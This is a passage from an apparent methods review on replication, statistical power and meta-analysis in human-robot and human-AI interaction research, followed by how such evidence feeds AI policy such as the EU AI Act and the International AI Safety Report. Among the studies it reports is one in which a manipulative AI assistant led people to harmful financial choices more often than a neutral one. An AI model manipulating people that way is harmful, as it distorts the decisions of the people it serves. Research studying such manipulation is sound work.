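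Her point about field studies is strong. Testing the 400 people in the example plan for 45 minutes each would take 300 hours of laboratory time, and the result would apply to only one robot and one kind of mistake. Researchers might learn more about whether workers come to trust a robot over several months by spending those hours in three warehouses. But if results change with every new group of people, that is also a reason to be careful with general claims such as "people trust robots too much", whichever method produced them.

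Planning an analysis in advance does not require a large sample. A researcher with one class of 25 children can write down beforehand which behaviour she will count and which children she will leave out. This helps small studies most, because excluding one child can change the result.

Fischer objects to hypotheses as well as sample sizes. She argues that nobody can predict how conversations between people and robots will develop, and she sees no difference between reporting that a hypothesis failed and saying at the start that one can't know what will happen. She is largely right about failed hypotheses, but the difference matters when an open-ended study finds something striking, because readers need to know that it was one of many patterns the researcher could have noticed. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues cite researchers who argue that preregistration helps here by making clear that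 a study is exploratory. They also describe a project in which 295 qualitative researchers helped draw up a 13-item list for preregistering qualitative studies.

Fischer calls the primer "a great paper" for training students, but she fears that reviewers will apply its standards to research on different questions, such as a close analysis of how one care-home resident answers a robot. Such a study doesn't need a p-value or 64 residents to show how a misunderstanding develops turn by turn. However, it can't show how often such misunderstandings happen or whether an apology makes them rarer.

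## What replications and pooled analyses have found

Fischer expects many controlled robot studies to give different results with other people or other tasks. Researchers can check this with a direct replication, which repeats the original study as closely as possible, or a conceptual replication, which tests the same hypothesis by different means, such as with another robot. They can also pool existing studies in a meta-analysis. Research on trust in machines has several meta-analyses but only a handful of replications.

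### One trust result, tested three more times

Ullman and Malle's "Human-Robot Trust: Just a Button Press Away" (2017) reported that people trust a robot more when they are "in the loop", meaning involved in its actions. The effect was significant in an experiment with 42 people, but the researchers doubted it. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) reports that the effect disappeared when Ullman and Malle's team repeated the work with larger samples.

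Ullman, Aladia and Malle published those repeats in 2021. According to *Crisis Ahead?*, they worried that the original sample was too small, so they used power analyses to plan three new studies: a conceptual replication with a different robot, a direct replication with the same robot, and an online comparison. All three failed to reproduce most of the original results, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive.

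The table shows how likely each study was to detect effects of three sizes, assuming it compared two equal groups. With 42 people, an effect had to be at least d = 0.62 to reach significance.

| Study | People | Power if d = 0.62 | Power if d = 0.4 | Power if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Different robot | 140 | 95% | 65% | 22% |
| Same robot | 200 | 99% | 80% | 29% |
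| Online | 396 | over 99% | 98% | 51% |

If the true effect were as large as the original study needed for significance, it would be almost impossible for all three replications to miss it. They would all miss a true d of 0.4 less than 1% of the time, and a true d of 0.2 about 27% of the time. The replications therefore rule out an effect large enough for the original study to detect, but involvement may still raise trust slightly. It is reasonable to call the original result a false positive, though a small real effect that the original study greatly exaggerated would produce much the same results.

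### How to judge a replication

Suppose another team repeats the parcel experiment with 200 people per group. The original had 30 per group and found that apologies raised trust by d = 0.6. The new team finds d = 0.2 (p = 0.046). There are at least three ways to decide whether the replication succeeded.

The simplest way to judge a replication is to ask whether the new result is significant and in the same direction as the original. This one barely passes. But whether a replication passes depends heavily on the size of the new study. If the second team had recruited 20 people per group and found a d of 0.5, the p-value would have been 0.12 and the replication would have failed, even though its estimate would have been much closer to the original than the one the team actually found.

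The team could also test whether the two estimates agree, allowing for the uncertainty in both. They differ by 0.4 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.94), so chance alone could explain the gap. This standard is flawed because it is easier to meet when the original study was imprecise. The original interval here ran from about 0.08 to 1.12, which is compatible with almost any positive result.

The last approach is to ask whether the original study could have detected the effect that the replication estimates. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed a version of this in 2015. He tests whether the replication's estimate is significantly smaller than the effect that would have given the original study 33% power. For the parcel study, that effect is a d of 0.40, and the replication's estimate is significantly smaller because its 90% interval ends at about 0.37. The original study had only about 12% power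 to detect a d of 0.2, so its data were poor evidence that apologies raise trust, even though they may.

Data Colada applied this reasoning to two replications of one finding, which gave nearly identical results with people from different online sources. The effects were so small that the original study would have had only about 8% power to detect them. The original result could have been a false positive, or the effect could be real but much smaller than first reported. Combining the two replications gave a p-value of 0.071, which did not settle the question.

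A replication planned around the published effect can also be too small. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* is a class project on how people judge empathy from humans and from AI. Its planned sample of 350 is based on the original effect of d = 0.34, while the original study had about 800 participants. If the true effect is half the published one, 350 people would give only about 35% power.

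### Replications with robots

Many researchers assume that people treat machines as social beings, and much of the early support for this came from small experiments. In one, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance on the same computer, on a different one or on paper. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, as if they were being polite to it. With ten people per group, a difference had to be at least about d = 0.9 to reach significance, and the significant effects ranged from 1.07 to 2.06.

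Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the politeness effect in 2020 with a humanoid robot in place of the computer. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that they had 107 participants, a number based on a power analysis, and found no significant effect even though a robot gives stronger social cues. With two equal groups, that sample has 80% power to detect a d of about 0.55 or more. The result is therefore good evidence against effects as large as the original ones, but weak evidence against small effects. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register, lists one replication in its entry for the original study, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, and labels it "failed". That label is based on a sentence in the abstract, so it does not show which effect sizes remain possible.

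Strait, Lier and colleagues (2020) had more success in *A three-site reproduction of the Joint Simon Effect with the NAO robot*. When people share a button-pressing task with a partner, they respond faster if the signal appears on the same side as their button, even though its position is irrelevant. The effect is much weaker when they do their half of the task alone. Earlier work suggested that a humanlike robot could act as the partner. Three teams, in Germany, the United States and Mexico, ran the experiment with 47, 51 and 72 people, using shared software and detailed documentation of the set-up.

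Riek, Gunes and colleagues, who organised a reproducibility theme at the HRI 2020 conference, write that the effect held across populations and settings, but that people's sense of the robot as an agent did not strengthen it. Two sites could not test a second hypothesis, about how people perceived the robot, because of lost data. The samples were reasonable for finding the basic effect at each site, since everyone served as their own comparison, but too small to show that it was equally strong everywhere. A comparison of the two smallest sites would have had 80% power only for a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations.

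Wijnen and colleagues (2020) ran a cheaper replication that replaced the original study's physical robot with one in virtual reality. They did not reproduce the original result, but they had only 38 participants. If they compared two groups, they had 80% power only for effects above d = 0.9. A null result from so few people would be uninformative even with the original robot, and the change to virtual reality could also explain it.

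Irfan, Kennedy and colleagues (2018), in *Social Psychology and Human-Robot Interaction*, planned to test whether people perform differently when a robot watches them. Psychologists have reported since 1898 that the presence of others changes performance, an effect called social facilitation. The team first tried to reproduce the effect with a human observer. In one experiment, 25 people matched coloured shapes on a tablet alone, and 20 did so with someone sitting in the room. In another, 31 people added numbers for money while a supposed software bug displayed the answers, making it easy to cheat. The observer had no significant effect on speed, accuracy or cheating, so the team never ran the robot conditions.

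Their first experiment contradicts the older research less than it seems to. People with an observer matched shapes slightly faster, as predicted, with a d of about 0.3. That is near the top of the range of average effects, 0.03 to 0.36, in a meta-analysis of 241 studies that the team cites. With 45 people, the experiment had only about 10% power to detect a d of 0.2. The shape task was also so easy that people got 98% or 99% of the matches right, which left little room for improvement.

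In the second experiment, the people working alone felt more observed than those with an observer in the room (p = 0.038). Irfan and colleagues suspect that taking part in a study is enough to make people feel watched. If so, they never created the difference whose effects they wanted to measure. Spitale and colleagues describe this work as a failure to replicate social facilitation "with robots", but no participant met a robot. The work is a reason for caution about borrowing effects from psychology, but it is not direct evidence of how people respond to machines.

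### A replication that confirmed part of a theory

*A Gender-Controlled Replication Study on Deconstructed Trustee Theory*, by Bejarano and Williams, replicated a 2021 experiment on whether people trust a robot's body or its identity, which are separable because one robot's voice and personality can move into another robot's body. In the original videos, a yellow robot called Honey stayed with the viewer while a purple one called Bumble flew off and either discovered an air leak or caused one. The yellow body then reported the news in either Honey's voice or Bumble's. Since "Honey" might sound feminine and warm and "Bumble" masculine and clumsy, the new study gave the robots either two men's names or two women's names.

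Of the three main findings the paper lists from the original study, only one clearly held up in the online replication with 189 people, although the abstract says the replication verified key findings. When the purple robot had caused the leak, people again lost more trust in its identity than in its body. The researchers did not reproduce the other two findings, that people trusted the yellow body less than the identity inside it, and that they saw the yellow body as a less suitable object of trust after Bumble had spoken through it. They did find large losses of trust in both the yellow body and its usual identity in that condition, which is a new result.

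For the effects it found, the paper reports Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. They range from 11 to 100, so the data were at least 11 times as likely if the effects exist as if they do not. The paper reports none for the two effects it did not find, so readers cannot know whether the data are evidence against those effects or are too few to tell. Each of the experiment's eight versions had only 21 to 27 people.

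The theory is hard to disprove. It predicts that people may trust a robot's body and its identity to different degrees, and that different actions or ways of speaking may affect trust in each differently. Almost any difference between the conditions would fit. The replicated finding is good evidence for one specific prediction, that people blame a robot's identity more than its body. The new findings still need to be replicated, preferably by another team, since Tom Williams worked on both studies.

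### Chatbots and advice from algorithms

Changes in the technology complicate replications of chatbot studies. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated a 2019 study of chatbots that write in a conversational, human style, partly to test whether the findings still hold now that chatbots have improved. The human style still gave people a greater sense of social presence, but the researchers replicated the original results only in part, generally with smaller effects. The smaller effects could mean that the first estimates were exaggerated or that people in 2019 were more impressed by a friendly chatbot, and a single replication cannot separate these explanations.

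*Revisiting human-machine trust*, a 2021 study by Lee and colleagues listed in the FLoRA Replication Atlas, used a simulated pasteurizer plant to repeat an experiment on trust in industrial automation that Muir and Moray published in 1996. People's experience of automated systems changed a great deal in those 25 years, so even an exact copy of the task would test a different population.

Studies of algorithmic advice can seem to contradict each other because they ask different questions. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms a human forecaster, which they called algorithm aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and noted that the idea of aversion had already spread to the business press. Their participants mostly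 had not seen the algorithm fail, so both findings can be true, and the second is not a failed replication of the first. Together, the studies give reason to doubt any general claim that people either dislike or like advice from machines.

Others can check the aversion study's numbers using its original data. *Reproducing the original findings*, part of a course on replication, re-runs the analysis of one of the study's experiments from those data before planning a new experiment. It recommends this as a first step because minor errors are common and the re-analysis occasionally fails to reproduce a finding.

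Direct replications of experiments on deceptive or manipulative machines appear to be very rare. The best substitute is repetition within a study, as in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, which used two groups of interrogators. This protects against a chance result, but the same team's choice of task and prompts affects the results from both groups.

### Why these cases give no replication rate

*Crisis Ahead?* describes four HRI replication projects, three of which did not reproduce the original findings. Four projects are too few to estimate precisely how often replications in the field fail. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share that fail would run from about 19% to 99%.

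The studies chosen for replication are also far from a random sample. Ullman and colleagues chose to replicate their own study because they doubted it. Suppose 30% of a field's findings are false, and researchers suspect 40% of the false findings and 5% of the true ones. If they replicate only the findings they suspect, 77% of the findings they test will be false.

Failed replications are also harder to publish because, Riek and colleagues write, reviewers in HRI favour new ideas and positive results. The replications they describe from HRI 2020 include several successes. One team successfully extended to Kazakh a method in which children learn to write by teaching a robot. Another confirmed that researchers in Europe can study reactions to self-driving cars by hiding the driver, although online participants were less convinced that the car drove itself. A third found that a robot that follows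 people's gaze seemed more socially present to adults watching online, but not to children who interacted with it. Nobody knows whether suspicion of the original findings or publication bias more strongly affects which replications appear, so the published cases cannot be adjusted to estimate a replication rate.

Psychology has better estimates of its replication rate because large teams selected and repeated many studies. In the best-known project, researchers repeated 100 studies and judged that 39 had replicated. HRI borrows many methods from psychology and often uses small samples, so it would be surprising if most of its findings replicated, though this argument is only by analogy.

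Researchers also disagree about what a low replication rate means. Davis-Stober (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, notes that well under half of the replications in one body of work reached significance, then describes two objections to calling this a crisis. Daniele Fanelli argues that even in a healthy science some findings will not replicate, since methods and populations change. Richard Shiffrin and colleagues go further and say that science may need a good deal of nonreplicable work to progress. This is a fair defence of exploratory research, but it does not help someone who has to act on a particular finding without knowing whether it will replicate.

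### Many Robots

Following the Many Labs projects in psychology, human-robot interaction researchers have proposed Many Robots, a project in which several laboratories would repeat the same studies with real robots and broad samples of people. A 2024 IEEE RO-MAN workshop, *Towards Conducting Non-Trivial, Multi-Site Replication Studies of Human-Robot Interaction Research*, described the size of the field's replicability problem as "yet unknown" and aimed to write a playbook for such projects.

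Many Robots was still a proposal at the second workshop, IEEE RO-MAN's *Best Practices for Enabling Reproducible & Replicable Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025). The organisers still had to work out which studies to repeat, which robots to use, how to get many sites to join, and how to persuade the original researchers to cooperate. They were working on how to choose the studies. Critics have accused projects in other fields of picking studies that were easy to run, famous or likely to replicate, so the organisers want the HRI community to choose studies by how much researchers would learn from repeating them.

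Experiments with custom-built robots are harder to replicate than the on-screen psychology experiments in Many Labs, because other labs can't easily copy the robot. Riek and colleagues cite a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 pointed to source code that someone could build and run, and only one of those ran without extensive extra work.

Replication across several laboratories would be worthwhile even if each could test only a few people. Suppose the true effect of an apology varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 0.2, because their robots, rooms and volunteers differ. One laboratory with 400 participants would measure its own effect precisely, but its estimate could easily be 0.44 away from the average across laboratories. With the same total number of participants, ten laboratories testing 40 people each would get within about 0.23 of that average.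 They could also estimate how much the effect varies between laboratories, which a single laboratory cannot do.

### How pooling works

A meta-analysis combines existing studies in much the same way, except that nobody coordinated them. The analyst converts each result to a common scale, such as Cohen's d, and takes a weighted average. If all the studies estimate the same true effect, each should have a weight of 1/v, where v is the square of its standard error. For two groups of n people, v is about 2/n, so a study ten times as large gets ten times the weight.

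Studies with different robots and tasks probably have different true effects. A random-effects analysis therefore estimates the average of a whole range of true effects. It adds the variance of those effects, written τ² (tau squared), to each study's own uncertainty:

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

The table applies both methods to three invented experiments on apologies.

| People per group | Observed d | Weight with one true effect | Weight with random effects |
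|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.9 | 10% | 24% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 21% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 69% | 44% |
| **Pooled d** | | **0.29** | **0.45** |

The random-effects method gives the two smaller studies more weight, because one large study cannot represent every setting. This raises the estimate from 0.29 to 0.45, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.93. The extra weight is sensible if apologies worked better in the smaller studies for some real reason, but it makes the estimate less accurate if their large effects came from luck and selective publication.

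Variation between true effects is called heterogeneity. Analysts often report it as I², the share of the observed variation beyond what sampling chance would produce. In the example it is 67%. I² also depends on the size of the studies, so it does not measure how much the effects differ in practice. It is about 93% when true effects have a standard deviation of only 0.05 and each study has 10,000 people per group, but about 40% when the standard deviation is 0.3 and each study has 15 people per group.

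The standard deviation of the true effects, τ, is more useful. If apologies have an average effect of 0.3 and τ is also 0.3, an apology would reduce trust in about one setting in six. A narrow confidence interval around the average would not show this. The narrow interval given earlier for the correlation between explainability and trust describes the average correlation, not the range a designer should expect across systems.

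*Crisis Ahead?* describes several meta-analyses of robot studies in which effects varied widely, covering personal space, robots at work, and trust between children and robots. The variation could come from differences among the robots or participants, or from poor questionnaires, and the studies of children also defined trust inconsistently. Without a theory that predicts which differences matter, researchers can attribute any failed replication to some detail that changed.

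### What missing results do to an average

Pooling reduces chance error but keeps any bias that the studies share. Suppose the true effect is a d of 0.2 and many teams test it with 20 people per group. If journals published only significant results in the expected direction, the published average would be about 0.78. If they also published a fifth of the other results, the average would be about 0.34. Pooling 100 studies from this second case would give a narrow 95% interval, roughly 0.27 to 0.42, that excludes the true value.

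Analysts look for publication bias by plotting each study's effect against its precision. Without bias, small studies should scatter evenly around the average but more widely than large ones, so the plot looks like a funnel. If small null results are missing, one side of the funnel is thin. Egger's test checks for this asymmetry, and the trim-and-fill method estimates how many studies are missing and adds estimated results for them. Neither method can identify the cause of the asymmetry. Small studies might instead have larger effects because a team working with 20 people can give each of them a more vivid experience. Both methods also have little power when there are few studies.

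*Crisis Ahead?* reports a hint of bias in the funnel plot of a meta-analysis of 26 studies on personality and robots. Irfan and colleagues use an older check, the fail-safe N, which is the number of unpublished null results that would make a pooled effect nonsignificant. By the usual rule, it should exceed five times the number of published effects plus ten. For the claim that an observer slows people down on complex tasks, there were 54 published effects, so the threshold was 280, but the fail-safe N was only 160. The rule is crude because it considers only significance and assumes that the missing results average zero, but this case shows that a textbook effect may not remain significant once unpublished results are included.

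In psychology, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared 15 meta-analyses with large multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. The pooled estimates were on average almost three times as large as the replication results, and statistical corrections for publication bias did not fix the overestimation. Nobody can make this comparison for trust in robots until something like Many Robots exists. Until then, it is safer to treat pooled effects in human-robot interaction as upper estimates, especially where most of the studies are small.

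### Trust in robots

The best-known meta-analyses of trust in robots come from a team led by Peter Hancock. The first, in 2011, found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors measured, and an average effect size (d) of 0.71 in experiments. The robot's performance mattered most. An update in 2021 drew on 45 studies and grouped the influences on trust into those related to the person, the robot and the setting.

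An average d of 0.71 is large for research on people, but it is hard to interpret. It combines factors as different as a robot's reliability and its appearance, so it isn't the effect of any one thing a designer could change. It also comes from a small literature in which only large effects were easy to detect. *Crisis Ahead?* reports that effects in the 2021 update were mostly small to moderate, and that inconsistent statistics in the original papers were a problem. The ranking of factors is more believable than the average effect size, because many different experiments have found that people lose trust in robots that work badly, and this effect is strong enough for small studies to detect.

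The trust-repair meta-analysis described earlier found a small average benefit, but that average combines denials with more effective strategies, so the best strategy may work somewhat better than the average suggests. Publication bias, if present, would instead make the average too high.

### People working with AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people, AI systems and the two together performed the same task. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64, on a scale similar to Cohen's d, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

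AI advice usually improves people's decisions, but people lose some of the benefit by overruling good advice or accepting bad advice. As a result, on many tasks the AI alone would have done better than the person and the AI together. Both results come from the same experiments, so reporting only one would mislead readers.

The average of −0.23 matters less than the variation behind it. A person and an AI together tended to beat either alone when the person was better at the task, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The combination also did relatively better on tasks that involved creating something than on tasks that involved choosing between options. Experiments with more capable AI systems would therefore have a different average, even if people used advice in the same way. So −0.23 is a poor forecast for current systems, though the pattern is more likely to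 last.

Vaccaro and colleagues preregistered their analysis and named publication bias as a possible limitation. The direction of any bias is less obvious than usual, because some journal editors may prefer experiments in which people and AI succeed together, while others may find failures more interesting.

### AI persuasion

The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues tested whether AI persuades better than people and found an average difference of 0.02, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.09. It pooled only 12 estimates from seven studies, but the studies are large for this field, so the average is precise.

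The estimates varied more than chance would explain, with an I² of 76%. The researchers tested whether the AI model, conversation design and topic explained this variation. None of these factors was significant alone, though together they explained 82% of the variation between studies. With only 12 estimates, three factors can fit a lot of noise, so this result is useful mainly for choosing what to test in new experiments.

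The checks for publication bias gave conflicting results. Egger's test was significant (p = 0.018), which suggests that small and large studies had different findings, but trim-and-fill found no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk is low, though seven studies are too few to support that much confidence.

The near-zero average compares AI with human persuaders, so it doesn't mean that AI fails to persuade. Both may change people's minds, as chatbots did in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

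## How the findings reach AI policy

Officials rarely read experiments and mostly rely on reviews, the most prominent of which on AI risks is the International AI Safety Report. More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published its second edition in February 2026. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and its findings were meant to inform a summit in India that month. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026). The conclusions officials draw from it therefore depend on how its writers describe each study.

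### Claims traced to their studies

The Safety Report's main claim about manipulation is that talking with AI systems in laboratory studies can measurably change people's beliefs. This is well supported by evidence that includes the preregistered political persuasion experiment with 76,977 people. The main effects in that experiment were far too large and precise to be due to chance. The report also correctly says that evidence from real-world settings is limited and that studies of personalisation have conflicting results. A table in the report gives the experiment's effect as 12 percentage points without specifying the conditions, but the average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

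The Safety Report also claims that AI can influence beliefs at least as effectively as people who aren't experts. Its example is an experiment with 1,242 people who answered trivia questions. AI systems shifted their beliefs about the right answer by 17 percentage points, and human persuaders shifted them by 9. The report cites the paper as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, but the paper now has a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

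The general claim is fair, but the example is unusually favourable to AI. In the same table, AI-written propaganda moved people by 21.2 points and real propaganda by 23, while AI-written messages on policy issues moved them by 9 points and human-written ones by 8. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no average difference between AI and people, and they cite studies in which AI did worse.

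On over-reliance, the Safety Report cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people. According to the report, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if correcting took extra effort or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI. The participants were online workers who checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers themselves, including the errors. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a figure had to enter the correct one, whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

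Only the requirement to enter a replacement made a clear difference. People who had to do so rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), although this gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other variables. The Safety Report mentions the missed errors but not the overall accuracy, so a reader would assume the extra effort made people's work worse.

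The finding about attitudes is correlational, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to like AI. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants took. People who liked AI may have differed in other ways that made them miss errors.

The experiment is also weak evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. The researchers told all participants that the figures came from an AI, so nobody knows whether they would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully. Participants caught 82% of simple slips such as swapped digits, but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. Many may have missed these errors because the rules confused them, rather than because they trusted the AI too much.

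### Numbers that change meaning

According to the Safety Report, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. The figure matches a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or 21% of its original level, so "6%" makes the decline look less than a third as large as it was.

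The word "ability" makes the finding sound more certain than it is. The researchers compared different patients in different months, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The AI was also a specialised tool for reading images, while the Safety Report is about general-purpose systems. The legal blog Inside Privacy repeats the 6% in its summary, so lawyers who read only the blog get a figure that is partly wrong and stated with too much certainty.

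The Safety Report describes a study in which people took text by GPT-4o for human writing 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* changed this to 77% of participants, turning a share of judgements into a share of people. Neither version gives the rate at which the judges took a real person for a human, and without it readers can't know whether the judges could tell GPT-4o from a person.

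### Rules that cite no experiment

The European Union's AI Act covers both manipulation and over-reliance, but neither relevant article cites an experiment. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if people make a decision they would not otherwise have made and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm.

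An experiment can show that manipulation caused more harmful choices in a group, but seldom that it caused a particular person's choice. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people switched to a harmful financial option 61% of the time with a manipulative assistant and 28% of the time with a neutral one. Even if the manipulative assistant never deterred anyone from switching, 28 of every 61 people who switched with it would have switched anyway, and nobody can tell which ones.

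Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and to help overseers stay aware of their "possible tendency" to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for reducing this bias between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Article 14 duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

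Article 14's phrase "possible tendency" suits the mixed evidence on automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four gave experts realistic tasks from their own field. Among the nine, those with similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Article 14 also cites no evidence on whether making overseers aware of the bias reduces it.

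Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among important decision-makers, and cites no experiment. The code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, but it sets no effect size at which manipulation becomes unacceptable.

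Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviours in high-stakes settings, and severe harm can reasonably be expected as a result. The threshold includes no number and cites no experiment. A number would be hard to choose because it would depend on what the model is compared with, as it did in the company's own experiment with written cards.

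OpenAI applied a risk threshold to experimental results in August 2024, when it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium because of the model's performance with text. The company had compared AI-written articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was not more persuasive overall, but it exceeded the human articles in 3 of 12 cases. If "exceeded" means only that the AI had a higher average, two equally persuasive sources would produce about six such cases. If it means a statistically significant advantage, chance alone would produce 0.3 such cases on average, so three would be a real warning. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would handle the issue through other policies.

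### An experiment on human oversight

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran an experiment on whether human oversight prevents discrimination by AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models used age, income, education and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

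In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each made 12 choices between two applicants. No AI advice was given to 460 of them, while 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic model. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses, published their data and code, and used an analysis that accounts for each person making 12 choices. Few experiments on trust in AI meet all of these standards.

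Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The paper estimates these preferences separately for each group, so supporting the claim that the fair AI reduced bias also requires testing the difference between groups. The professionals followed the AI only a little, choosing an applicant about 55% of the time even when the AI's overall grade for that applicant was two steps higher.

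The Commission's staff have summarised these results in ways that point to different policies. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which suggests that the professionals' own biases are the main problem. EU Policy Lab (2025) wrote that overseers were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not it was fair, and that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". The later summary sounds more like a description of blind trust, although the conference paper reports aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

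The claim that people were equally likely to follow both kinds of AI is based on a failure to find a difference, and the paper reports no equivalence test. But the sample is large enough to make the claim a reasonable summary. If two choices by the same person correlate at 0.1, the confidence interval for the difference would extend only about 3 percentage points either way.

The claim that oversight does not prevent discrimination is easier to misread. Oversight left some discrimination in place, but it was still a useful check compared with letting the same AI decide alone. The generic AI would have chosen the applicant with the higher grade every time. The professionals did so only slightly more than half the time, so they removed most of the AI's influence. They also added preferences of their own, and most of them would have earned more by always following the AI.

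The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), says that policies often assume oversight will automatically counteract AI bias, and that the study "overturns that assumption". One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that oversight works automatically, but it cannot show how often oversight fails in real hiring. The professionals in this experiment earned about €4 to €6 on average, while real recruiters meet the candidates, answer to colleagues and can face legal action.

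The experiment came too late to influence the original wording of article 14, which the European Commission proposed in 2021. Gaudeul and colleagues hope the experiment will inform standards and guidelines for applying the article. The Commission says on its project page that the research will help show whether AI oversight needs strict rules or softer measures. The experiment is not well suited to that question, because no condition tested a measure aimed at overseers, such as training them or making them justify their decisions.

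The British government also runs its own experiments. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in total. If that total includes the political persuasion experiment, which the institute's researchers helped run, most of the participants come from that one study, so the total is a poor guide to the statistical power of the others.

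### How a weak result becomes a policy error

An exaggerated effect can make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose people accept wrong advice from an AI 40% of the time, and a warning lowers this to 35%. A trial with 50 people per group has only about 8% power to detect that difference, and the observed difference has to be at least about 19 points to be significant. A regulator who reads about a trial that found a significant reduction would therefore expect the warning to cut the rate to about 21% or less. For every 100,000 pieces of wrong advice, people would accept 35,000, at least about 14,000 more than the regulator expected.

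Officials can also mistake a nonsignificant result for proof of no difference. The Safety Report says that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are "just as likely to be deceived", and cites the Turing test by Jones and Bergen. The most successful chatbot in that test played 254 games. If half of its interrogators knew a lot about AI, the confidence interval for the difference between the halves would extend about 11 percentage points either way. Knowledge of AI could therefore help a fair amount without the study detecting it, and an official who took "just as likely" literally might wrongly cancel a programme to teach people about AI.

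Counting studies with and without an effect can also make a danger seem absent, because the count ignores the size of each study. In a hypothetical case, a government might exempt trained professionals from oversight rules because four studies of experts found no automation bias. Studies of experts are often small, so they can miss a bias that exists.

A third kind of error comes from quoting one result out of several. The Safety Report says one study suggests that AI becomes about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it. This matches Hackenburg and colleagues' result for models they had tuned themselves, all in the same way. For models tuned by companies, which are the ones most people use, the interval included both 1.8 and zero. A regulator who relied on the single figure might use computing power to decide which models to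 test for manipulation, and miss a smaller model that its developer had tuned to persuade.

### Acting on weak evidence

Policies rarely depend on a single effect. The Safety Report cites nine studies for its claim that AI-generated content can change people's opinions and behaviour, so a mistake in one of them would matter little. Besides catching errors, human oversight makes someone responsible for a decision and gives the people affected by it someone to appeal to, which would be worth something even if overseers corrected few mistakes.

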